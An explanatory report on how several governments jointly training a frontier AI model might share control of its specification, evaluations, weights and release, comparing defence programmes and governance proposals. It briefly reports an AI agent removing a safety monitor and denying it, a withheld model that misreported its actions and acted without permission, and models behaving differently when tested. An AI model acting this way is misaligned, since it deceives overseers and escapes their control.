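# Who decides the safety settings of a frontier AI model trained by several governments

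## What safety settings are, and why governments might train a model together

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and search a computer network for weaknesses. Private companies, mostly American and Chinese, have trained nearly all of them, and each company decides what its own models will refuse to do. Several governments may soon pay for and train such a model together. They would have to agree on its safety settings, meaning everything that determines what the model will refuse, allow or report. Nobody has yet settled who would decide these settings for a joint model. But states have fought for eighty years over similar powers in the aircraft, missiles and nuclear weapons they developed together, and those disputes are the closest thing to evidence of how governments would share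 control of a model.

### Where the settings come in

Training starts with pre-training, in which developers collect an enormous body of text and other data and the model predicts it one fragment at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that the correct fragments become slightly more probable. The choice of data is a safety setting, even though nobody writes rules about weapons or privacy at this stage. A developer who removes papers on making viruses more dangerous will get a model with less knowledge of how to do it. One government's health ministry might want to include those papers for vaccine work, while another government's security service wants to exclude them. The losing side cannot easily reopen the argument, because repeating pre-training is very expensive.

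A model fresh from pre-training continues text. It does not reliably answer questions, and it has no consistent habit of refusing any. Post-training gives it both. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then let it write answers of its own and score them. A common method adjusts the weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β × D

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer and r is the reward for that answer. D measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift. Depending on which answers get a high r, training can teach the model to decline to design a nerve agent or to help when a defence ministry asks for one. The behaviour that r rewards is the training objective, which developers usually draw from a written specification of how they want the model to behave.

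Filters are programs, separate from the model, that read requests and answers and block some of them. An operator can change a filter without changing the model's weights, and can run different filters for different customers, which would suit partners whose laws differ. But filters restrict only people who use the model through the operator's servers, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the filters.

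The next step is evaluation, which tests what the model can do or tends to do. The safety settings are the choice of tests and testers, and the threshold at which a developer has to add protections or hold the model back. The last step is release, when the developer decides who may use the model, for which purposes, and in what form. If customers use the model through a server, the developer can keep logs, report misuse and cut off a customer. Anyone who receives the weights can run the model in private and retrain it, which can remove refusals added in post-training.

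### A written objective: the OpenAI Model Spec

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, publishes a specification of this kind called the Model Spec. It first published the document in 2024 and revised it on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgment for situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organise the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

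Any government could agree to those five. They also conflict with one another a good deal, as the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, so the substance lies in how the document ranks them and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI sets these priorities through a "chain of command". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), written about the version before October, explains that every rule and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should put the higher level first. Hard rules are at the top, and neither users nor the developers who build products on the model can override them. Below them are defaults, which people can change. For example, a hard rule forbids the model from helping a user make a bomb. If a user asks to be insulted for fun, the request only overrides a default against abuse, so the model should generally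 comply.

The top level is called "root", and according to Mowshowitz the Model Spec remains the only source of root-level instructions. OpenAI writes the Spec, so a consortium of governments that copied this design would have to decide who writes its own version.

Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's October revision moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. This change may matter little in practice, but OpenAI could make it without asking any other company. The revision also added a section requiring the model to support human oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down. That is fairly simple for one company, but a joint programme has to decide who oversees the model and who can order it to shut down. The hard rules raise a similar difficulty because they are meant partly to keep the model from breaking laws,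 and one of the seven governments may forbid some of what another requires.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to its Model Spec. Dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from research, safety, legal and other departments approves the final version. OpenAI reports that real consensus is often possible, especially once people write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make disagreements concrete. That is mildly encouraging for a committee of governments, but OpenAI's staff share an employer, and its executives can end an argument that goes on too long. OpenAI also usually aims to keep the Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do, whereas governments can take years to amend a treaty.

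Even partners who agreed on every word would not have settled the training objective. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation": it describes the behaviour that the company wants and leaves out the training recipe. The company also gives several reasons why its models depart from the text:

- Training can lag behind a change in the Spec.
- Training can teach something contrary to the Spec by accident.
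- No training process covers every situation that real users produce.
- A model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a week before the revision OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. A government that had signed the specification would know what its partners intended, but it would need tests to find out what the model does. OpenAI has published such tests, the Model Spec Evals, which use a small number of representative scenarios to check as many of the Model Spec's claims as possible.

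The Spec is also only part of the company's safety settings. A separate Preparedness Framework covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require, usage policies govern customers, and monitoring and enforcement run alongside the model. A joint programme that negotiated only a specification would leave most of these settings undecided.

### The four powers

Partners in a joint model would have to allocate four powers. The first is control of the training objectives, which covers the specification, the choice of data, and the scoring that turns the specification into rewards. The second is control of evaluations, which covers who tests the model, with how much access, and against which thresholds. The third is custody of the weights. The fourth is a deployment veto, the power to stop the model from being put to use, if the partners decide that any of them should have one.

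An agreement can give these powers to different bodies, but they do not stay separate for long. A partner that holds the weights can retrain the model for a different objective, run it without filters and ignore a veto, unless something other than the agreement prevents it. A partner that has a veto but no access to the tests must vote without knowing the results. Custody of the weights therefore probably matters most of the four, even though treaty drafters may well spend more time on the wording of the objectives.

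### How states build a weapon together

A joint defence programme starts with an intergovernmental agreement, which may be a treaty or a less formal memorandum. The governments use it to settle what they want built, how much each will pay, how many each expects to buy and who may sell the result abroad. They then set up a joint office, staffed by officials from the partner countries, to manage the programme and sign the main contracts. These contracts go to prime contractors, large firms that take responsibility for all or a major part of the system and hire smaller firms to help. The division of work among the partners' industries is called workshare, and governments usually tie it to what each of them pays or orders.

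The Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft, is an example of this pattern. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain manage the programme through a joint agency called NETMA, which contracts with Eurofighter GmbH, a company owned by the partner countries' aerospace firms. Each country has its own final assembly line. This costs more than sharing one line, but the governments accepted the extra cost because each wanted jobs and skills at home.

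Two kinds of control apply across this structure. One body has design authority, which is the final say over the system's design and any changes to it. Each government also keeps its own technology-release restrictions, which limit what its firms may share with foreigners, including partners. Both kinds of control have counterparts in a joint model, though the comparison doesn't hold in every respect.

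| Power over a model | Nearest equivalent in a defence programme | Where the comparison fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training objectives | Design authority | Engineers can usually trace a requirement to a part or a line of code. A written rule has no such place in the weights, and the model may not follow it. |
| Evaluations | Flight tests and certification | An aircraft flies the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A model may recognise a test and behave differently. |
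| Weights | Design data and software source code | A stolen blueprint still needs a factory. Copying weights costs almost nothing, and running them takes only suitable chips. |
| Deployment veto | Consent to third-party transfer, the sale of a joint system to an outside state | An aircraft needs spare parts for decades, so its suppliers keep some leverage. A copied model goes on running without its makers. |

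### Cost, dependence and the European Future AI Initiative

Governments have two main reasons to consider a joint model. Most countries lack the money, chips and specialists to train a frontier model alone. Buying access from a foreign company instead leaves a government dependent on a provider that can change what the model refuses or withdraw access. Such a cut-off happened in June 2026, when foreign users lost access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. A joint model would make each government dependent on its partners instead, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the agreement lets each partner keep.

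Both reasons appear in the case for the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which European leaders launched in Paris on December 2, 2026. The founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission, the EU's executive. The communiqué from the French president's office, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes a non-profit research lab for projects that are too long-term for private venture capital and require too much computing power and engineering for universities. It argues that no single European country or company could assemble the resources alone. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* adds that the initiative aims to rely less on American and Chinese providers, and says the lab should start operations in the second quarter of 2027.

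EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Its founding private partners, including Schwarz Digits and AMD, have committed €800 million in seed funding over five years. AMD is an American chip designer, so its involvement is somewhat at odds with the aim of technological sovereignty. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models, also for five years.

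That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. The communiqué's funding figures do not specify the type of chip. If the chips were Nvidia H100s, a widely used model introduced in 2022, and ran at 40% of their peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, a year's allocation would come to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 operations. A lab spends much of its computing time on experiments, so no single model would get the whole allocation, but a tenth of it would exceed that threshold.

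It is less clear whether EFAI will train a frontier model at all. Telecompaper describes a lab for frontier models, but the communiqué's heading for the research programme is "Beyond Large Language Models". MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reported plans for a non-profit "European Frontier AI initiative", probably the same project at an earlier stage, whose priorities included AI agents, robotics-style "physical AI" and models that simulate the world. EFAI is a civilian research venture, but it belongs in a comparison with defence programmes because several governments are pooling resources for advanced AI and will have to share control of the results.

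The communiqué's passages on purpose and funding name no body that would write training objectives, hold weights, set tests or approve a release. They describe the lab as open and its work as open science. If that includes publishing the weights, the founders will give up custody and any lasting veto over use, and disputes will shift to decisions made before publication. If it does not, the public computing time may affect custody, because training on several countries' machines could leave copies of the model in several countries, whatever the founders intended.

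The Commission has promised to speed up approval of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) for EFAI, a legal form that lets EU member states run digital projects together. European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education* describes one that eight member states and the Commission set up to share digital infrastructure and services for schools. Under the 2022 EU decision that created the form, an assembly of members votes on the main decisions and appoints a director. The Commission has no vote in the assembly, but it can veto decisions on work financed by centrally managed EU programmes. The statutes of EFAI's consortium will have to settle how votes are weighted, and whether the assembly ever decides on a specification or a release or leaves these to the director and the scientists.

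In its proposal for a European frontier AI body, the think tank CFG warns against requiring consensus. It wants boards and committees that mix technical and political members, and it cites earlier European projects as examples of what to avoid. It offers the founding of the UK AI Safety Institute, which moved quickly under Matt Clifford, as a partial template. But that institute answered to one government, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly a lab that answers to seven could move.

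### Three views on who should decide

One view is that a lead government or company should decide, with the other partners as funders and privileged customers. Its supporters expect faster decisions, clear responsibility when something goes wrong and fewer copies of the weights to guard. A second view is that the partners should decide by vote, since they all pay and bear the risk. A blueprint from Oxford sets out such an arrangement. A third view is that each partner should control its own copy. The partners would share the expensive pre-training, then each would do its own post-training and set its own rules of use. This would give them the most operational sovereignty, which is the ability to use, maintain and modify a system without another state's permission, but the model's safety would depend on the least careful partner.

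People who hold these views disagree partly about values, such as how much safety a state should trade for independence. Much of the disagreement, though, is over questions that evidence can inform:

- Does doing a share of the work bring a say over the training objectives? If it does, a partner could gain influence through its engineers even under a lead government. If it does not, workshare buys jobs and little else.
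- Can a state rely on a model whose weights it can neither hold nor change? The case for separate copies rests largely on the answer being no.
- Can partners check each other's training and testing? Without such checks, followers have to take the lead's word, and voters do not know what they are voting on.
- Can one partner's export law override the agreement? Voting rights are worth much less if a single government can lawfully withhold the model, or the chips that it runs on.
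- Is a deployment veto enforceable once more than one partner has the weights? Voting depends on some way to enforce it, and separate copies make that much harder.
- What happens when a partner leaves, or the others expel it? A departing state can return documents and lose its seat on the board, but nobody can be sure that it has deleted every copy of the weights.

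## The view that one lead government or company should decide

Most arguments for a single decision-maker begin with speed. A developer tests many versions of a model before release and repeatedly has to decide things that no specification covers, such as whether a bad score reflects a flaw in the model or in the test, which of two answers to reward, and whether a fix is worth another month of computing time. Staff at a company can settle such questions in a meeting, while delegates would first have to consult seven capitals. The delay would do most damage if a model already in use started causing harm and someone had to shut it down the same day. Dassault, the French aircraft maker, has claimed the lead of a joint European fighter on similar grounds.

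A single decision-maker also gives the public someone to blame. If a committee releases a dangerous model, each member can say that it lost the vote or trusted another member's tests. But a government answers only to its own voters and courts, so a Dutch citizen harmed by a decision made in Washington could not vote out the people who made it.

The risk of theft is a reason to keep the model's weights in one place, but not a reason to let one government or company decide the safety settings. Either a lead government or a voting assembly could keep a single copy or hand out several. If each site holding the weights had a 2% chance of having them stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be 2% with one site and about 13% with seven (1 − 0.98⁷). The 2% is only an illustration, and in practice the most careless site would probably add most of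 the risk.

The remaining argument is that a government that can afford most of a project's cost can often afford all of it, so it has little reason to join one in which smaller funders can outvote it. If so, partners who want the United States in a joint project will have to let it lead. The argument is much weaker for a group like EFAI's founders, none of which could easily pay for the whole project.

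### Belfield's US-led partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a detailed plan of this kind. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a public-private partnership in which the United States would train frontier models with democratic allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and Canada. They would pool money to cover the expected cost. Belfield thought the largest training run could reach 10^29 operations by 2030, which would take tens of millions of H100-class chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if more computing power stopped producing better models.

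One lead contractor would do the building with subcontractors from the partner countries, and the project would bring in chip designers, cloud providers and existing AI developers. The US government would secure land, permits and energy. The computing cluster would be in the United States, and American national security agencies would guard it. The partners would begin with a pilot model, then decide every year or two whether to pay for a bigger cluster.

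Belfield considers three ways for the partners to decide together: consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted partly by contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. All three could lead to gridlock or to the United States being outvoted. Belfield therefore expects the US government to make the main decisions, and to notify or consult its partners without giving them explicit decision rights. Allies could still negotiate terms before joining, object during the project, and leave. An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could oversee the project from outside.

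In return, allies would get access to the model in one of two ways. Users in partner countries could send requests to servers that the project runs, or the project could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country. Licensees could adapt the model for particular uses, while monitors checked that they did not copy it or train dangerous capabilities into it.

Belfield compares the second option, sending out the weights, to a central plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. The comparison makes the plan look safer than it is, because a power station uses up its fuel and inspectors can measure what remains, while copying the weights leaves the original unchanged. Sending out the weights would also give up much of the protection against theft that central control is supposed to provide.

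Belfield ranks the allied project against a private one and a purely national one on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgments. They support including allies, but they don't show whether the United States should outrank them, because the comparison leaves out an allied project whose members vote. To argue that it should, Belfield relies on the risk of gridlock and a guess about what the US government would accept.

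### How the F-35 partners shared decisions

Belfield's main precedent is the F-35, a stealth fighter that the United States developed with eight partner countries and with Lockheed Martin as prime contractor. Belfield describes three tiers of partners, which reflected their financial contributions, how much technology they received, their ability to bid for subcontracts and their place in the queue for aircraft.

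Britain, the only top-tier partner in the F-35 fighter program, contributed about $2 billion to development. Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands about $800 million to join the second tier, while Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey each paid between $100 million and $200 million to join the third. Together the partners paid less than a tenth of the development cost, which eventually passed $50 billion. They had no obligation to share the overruns, so the United States absorbed most of them, which helps explain why it kept control.

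The United States expected to pay roughly $400 billion to develop the F-35 and buy its whole fleet. Belfield gives that figure as the initial research and development cost and compares it to the price of a future AI cluster. F-35 partners have never shared a development bill as large as the one Belfield has in mind for AI, and much of what they paid later bought them their own aircraft.

An American officer runs the F-35 Joint Program Office near Washington. Partner countries post staff there, and their representatives sit on a steering board that seeks consensus on shared matters. The partners agreed to split the common costs of production and later upgrades according to how many aircraft each planned to buy, and the United States planned to buy more than three-quarters of them.

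The partners had the most influence early on, and over features that affected nobody else. Britain joined early enough to help write the requirements, and the vertical-landing version it wanted survived, partly because the US Marines wanted it too. Norway got a braking parachute for icy runways by helping to pay for it.

Britain had less success with the engine. Rolls-Royce was developing an alternative engine with the American company General Electric, and Britain objected when the Pentagon proposed cancelling it in 2006. Congress kept funding the work for several years, but the Pentagon ended it in 2011. Even as the top-tier partner, Britain depended on American legislators to protect the engine, because the partnership gave it no right to insist. The United States also decided which other countries could buy the aircraft, withheld software source code from its partners, and later removed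 Turkey from the programme.

A joint model would probably have equivalents of Norway's parachute. A partner might pay for better performance in its language, or for a filter that reflects its law. The training objective is more like the engine, since everyone who uses the same weights gets the same one. Unlike the parachute, which affects only Norway's aircraft, extra training for one partner changes the model for all of them unless the project does it on a separate copy.

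### When the developer decides

A variant of this view leaves the safety settings to the company that trains the model. The company knows the model best, and it can act quickly, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. According to Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more likely to push ahead without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

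So a single decision-maker can give up a valuable product on safety grounds. It's less clear that a group of governments would have done worse. If each government had a veto, any one of them could have stopped the release, and adding governments makes a refusal more likely. But a group would have more trouble agreeing beforehand on the safety standard for release, or on what to do next.

OpenAI also had an earlier model to sell and expected better ones soon. A consortium that trained one model every few years would have neither advantage, and governments that had spent billions would press for release. Zeff describes the decision to stop as rare for a major developer. OpenAI ran the tests, set the threshold and judged the result itself, so a partner would have had to trust the company's account of why it stopped.

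The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began when the department rejected Anthropic's rules for using its model, Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It cited its values and its testing, which suggested that Claude was not reliable enough for either use.

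On February 24, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from military work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The supply chain risk designation became formal in March.

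Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She set aside one designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

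On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

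The two courts also disagreed about how much control a developer has, which matters more for a joint model than who wins. The department had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it could. The court said that once Anthropic supplies a finished model, it can't see the department's requests, change the model or shut it down. It has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy, which is only a contract. The department and outside cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations.

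Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority's answer that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Both descriptions can be true. A customer that runs its own copy of the model is fairly safe from sudden interference, but it depends on the developer for the next version, and at the current pace of progress an old model loses much of its value within a year or so. A partner in a joint programme would be in the same position if it received each finished model but had no say in how the lead trained the next one.

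The dispute also suggests that a company decides only as long as its host government lets it. Judge Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. But Hegseth didn't get the contract he wanted. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the customer, at a cost it estimates in the billions of dollars. Supporters of developer control can fairly say that the company didn't give in. However, its customer had other suppliers, and partners who had paid for a single joint model would have no other supplier.

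### Buying shares instead of votes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a way to give other states a stake in a company without making them joint managers. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AI that matches people at most mental work, and investors anywhere, including foreign governments, could buy shares in them. The company would obey the laws of its host state, probably the United States, which could block a product or halt development until the company met safety standards. The host would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or force foreign owners to sell.

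Bostrom argues that property law is older and sturdier than any institution governments could invent for AI, and that powerful investors around the world would have their own reasons to defend it. He also thinks this approach is more likely to be adopted than a grander international scheme because it is close to how companies already operate. A nationalised American project would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership.

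A foreign government's say would depend on which shares it held. Bostrom's example has three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and a possible cap of 20% on any one country's holding. Suppose a company issued a million ordinary shares and 10,000 of the most powerful kind. A government that bought a fifth of the ordinary shares would have 200,000 of the 11 million votes, or 1.8%, while the owners of the powerful shares would have 91%. Bostrom wants votes as well as profits to be spread widely, but nothing in the model guarantees this. Shareholders also mostly elect directors and don't usually vote on what a product should refuse to do.

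Other governments could also regulate the company's products at home or, as a last resort, seize any data centres on their territory. But they would still depend mainly on the host's restraint, and the United States spent much of 2026 in court over its treatment of Anthropic. Foreign shareholders might have made that fight harder for Washington, though they probably wouldn't have prevented it. Bostrom acknowledges that a host worried about military uses might restrict foreign sales of the most capable systems, which would leave the other owners with dividends and an inferior product.

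### Paying for a system that another state controls

Whether a government or a company takes the lead, its partners would pay for a system that another state can change or withhold. The American side raised this objection in the Anthropic case. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises a brief that the think tank filed in support of the government. The brief argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court agreed that motive was irrelevant, holding that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". An allied defence minister could make the same objection to a model under Washington's control, but could not respond by blacklisting a contractor.

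One reply is that the lead could accept limits on its own power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes checks for a project run by the US government, though it takes no position on whether the government should centralise development. A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. At each checkpoint, one team would estimate the risks and a separate team would manage them. These checks would make reckless decisions less likely, which would benefit allies as well as Americans. They wouldn't help an ally whose interests differed from Washington's unless that ally had chosen some of the board's members.

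Supporters also argue that most partners would otherwise use a foreign company's model and risk another cut-off like the one from Mythos. In a US-led project, they would at least get consultation, contracts and a share of the benefits. Belfield adds that the lead would have to keep most partners reasonably content, because they could withdraw.

The strength of a partner's threat to leave depends on what it contributes. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to make the most advanced chips, and Taiwan is home to TSMC, which makes most of those chips. Either country could slow an American project considerably. A partner that contributes only money is easier to replace. Belfield thinks the allies could threaten to build a model without the United States, but calls this a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies rely on American protection.

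A partner's threat to leave is also strongest before it has paid, which is an advantage of Belfield's plan to fund one cluster at a time. The F-35 partners found it harder to leave once their industries had work on the aircraft. Canada's government won the 2015 election after promising not to buy the F-35. But it continued to pay into the programme, which kept Canadian firms eligible for contracts, and in 2023 it agreed to buy 88.

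## The view that the partners should decide by vote

Under Belfield's plan, America's allies could object to a decision but not vote on it. Supporters of joint decision-making want votes written into the founding agreement, so that the largest funder would need its partners' consent on at least some questions.

Supporters of a vote argue partly from legitimacy. Once hospitals, courts and ministries rely on a model, its safety settings start to work like public rules, because they affect what a patient can find out or which benefit claims look suspicious. If the Netherlands had a vote in a joint programme, Dutch citizens could at least hold their own minister responsible for using it badly. This accountability is limited, and it disappears if the partners keep their votes secret.

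Voting might also stop one state from turning the model against the others. *AGI and World Government*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, points out that a project's governing board would probably have the last word on how its AI behaves, even where the AI's written constitution is unclear. A government that controlled the board could therefore make the model serve its own ends. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives two reasons to trust a coalition of democracies more than a single democracy. Each member fears domination by the others, so it insists on checks. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader of a group is less likely to want this than a leader picked at random.

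Some invented numbers show how large that second effect could be. Suppose each of nine leaders had a 5% chance of wanting to abuse the model, independently of the others, and a decision needed the United States plus five of the other eight. The chance that enough leaders would want the abuse to approve it would be below one in a million, compared with one in twenty if a single leader decided. But real leaders' decisions aren't independent, because a war could change several minds at once and a powerful ally can put pressure on the rest.

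The remaining argument is that governments pay more willingly for something they help to control. The F-35 is consistent with this, because its partners paid little for an aircraft that the United States controlled. But it is weak evidence, since their small payments were also part of the reason the United States had control.

### From MAGIC to the Oxford blueprint

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), was an early proposal for a joint project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of the work people do. All advanced AI development would take place in a single, heavily guarded facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. The consortium's members would ban everyone else from training a model with more than about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU now presumes systemic risk. The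 United States and China could champion the project, any country could join, and members would share the benefits.

The three authors set aside whether such a ban was politically feasible. They recognised that wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, and suggested that many countries join the ban while only a few take part in the most advanced research. That would help with security, but most members would then depend on what those few countries told them.

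The Oxford blueprint, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), proposes a partnership without the United States or China. Its lead drafter works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and its 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The partners would be "bridge powers", countries with plenty of AI talent, data and computing power but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. The blueprint estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%.

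They think these countries must otherwise choose between dependency and weakness. Countries that adopt American or Chinese models risk being cut off, and they may also get inferior versions, have their data misused and inherit the supplier's safety settings in every application they build. If they avoid foreign models, their economies and armed forces fall behind.

The blueprint's cost projections explain why no bridge power could easily go it alone:

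| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These projections extend past growth rates, and their source urges caution about them. Still, EFAI's launch funding of just over €1 billion is only about a tenth of the projected price of a leading cluster in 2027. The blueprint proposes pooling public computing centres and betting on new methods that need less scale. It also hopes to attract researchers. Of the 100 most cited in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous because it includes people who left for American companies long ago and may not want to return.

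The blueprint is vaguer about who decides, and it sets no voting rule. It asks for oversight by the member states, with enough autonomy for the appointed leaders to act quickly, and it leaves the founders to choose whether to license the model, run it centrally or release it openly. It does argue that members with different interests would find it harder than a single state would to agree on withholding the technology from outsiders. This is an advantage if the model is safe to share, but the same disagreements could make an unsafe model harder to hold back.

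A partnership without a dominant funder would still have to choose a voting rule. If EFAI's seven member states had one vote each, four could pass a decision by simple majority. A two-thirds rule would require five votes, so any three states could block a decision.

### Forethought's draft treaty

Forethought's note on an international project is much more specific. It ends with a plain-English draft treaty for a project in which the United States is the largest member. Forethought calls the note a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but they are precise enough to check.

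The draft is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how member states voted in proportion to their use of the system, while Comsat, a private company set up by the US government, managed it for the first 15 years. Comsat began with about 61% of the votes under the interim agreements of 1964, but it could not make important decisions alone because they required at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's vote at 40%.

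The United States accepted limits of this sort in Intelsat, and later accepted tighter ones. But Intelsat's members all wanted much the same thing, satellites that carried calls reliably and cheaply, so they had less to disagree about than governments deciding what a model should refuse.

The draft treaty has nine founders. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is missing because Forethought hopes that China might join later. Together the founders have about 9% of the world's population, and Forethought concedes that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

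The draft divides ownership as follows:

- The United States gets 52% of the equity.
- The other eight founders share 15%.
- Countries in good standing share 10%. These are countries that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked the members.
- Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Founders invest in proportion to their equity, and votes are also proportional to equity. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions include setting the alignment targets (the fundamental parts of the specification), deploying the model and releasing its weights. These need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

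The treaty text in the appendix adds other major decisions, such as which company builds the model, who gets commercial rights to it, and whether to amend the treaty. One example of a constraint on the specification is that the model must not be loyal to any single country or person. Two-thirds of the votes would also be needed to approve a "responsible scaling policy", a term AI companies use for rules that set a model's safeguards according to its capabilities.

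Members would also promise not to train a model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval, which makes losing a vote more serious than in a weapons programme. A government that dislikes a joint fighter jet can try to build or buy another, but a member that disliked the joint model could not build its own frontier model without approval from the members who had outvoted it.

### Who could outvote whom

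With 52% of the equity, the United States would win every ordinary vote alone. It could also block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 48%. Whether it could pass a major decision alone depends partly on which equity has voting rights.

The appendix rules out votes for companies and individuals, but is less clear about whether the 10% set aside for countries in good standing carries votes. The general rule gives votes in proportion to equity, but the appendix lists influence over decisions as a benefit members get beyond what non-members get. That suggests non-members would receive profits without votes.

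| Equity that carries votes | US share of the votes | Nine founders' share | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders only (67% of equity) | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |
| Founders, and other countries that have bought 10% | 67.5% | 87.0% | Yes |
| Founders, and other countries that have bought all 23% | 57.8% | 74.4% | No |
| All equity | 52.0% | 67.0% | No |

The United States has two-thirds of the votes on its own as long as no more than 78% of the equity carries votes, since its 52% is two-thirds of 78%. If the reserved 10% doesn't vote, other countries would have to buy more than 11% of the equity to bring the United States below two-thirds. They might not be able to, because companies and individuals could buy most of the available 23% first.

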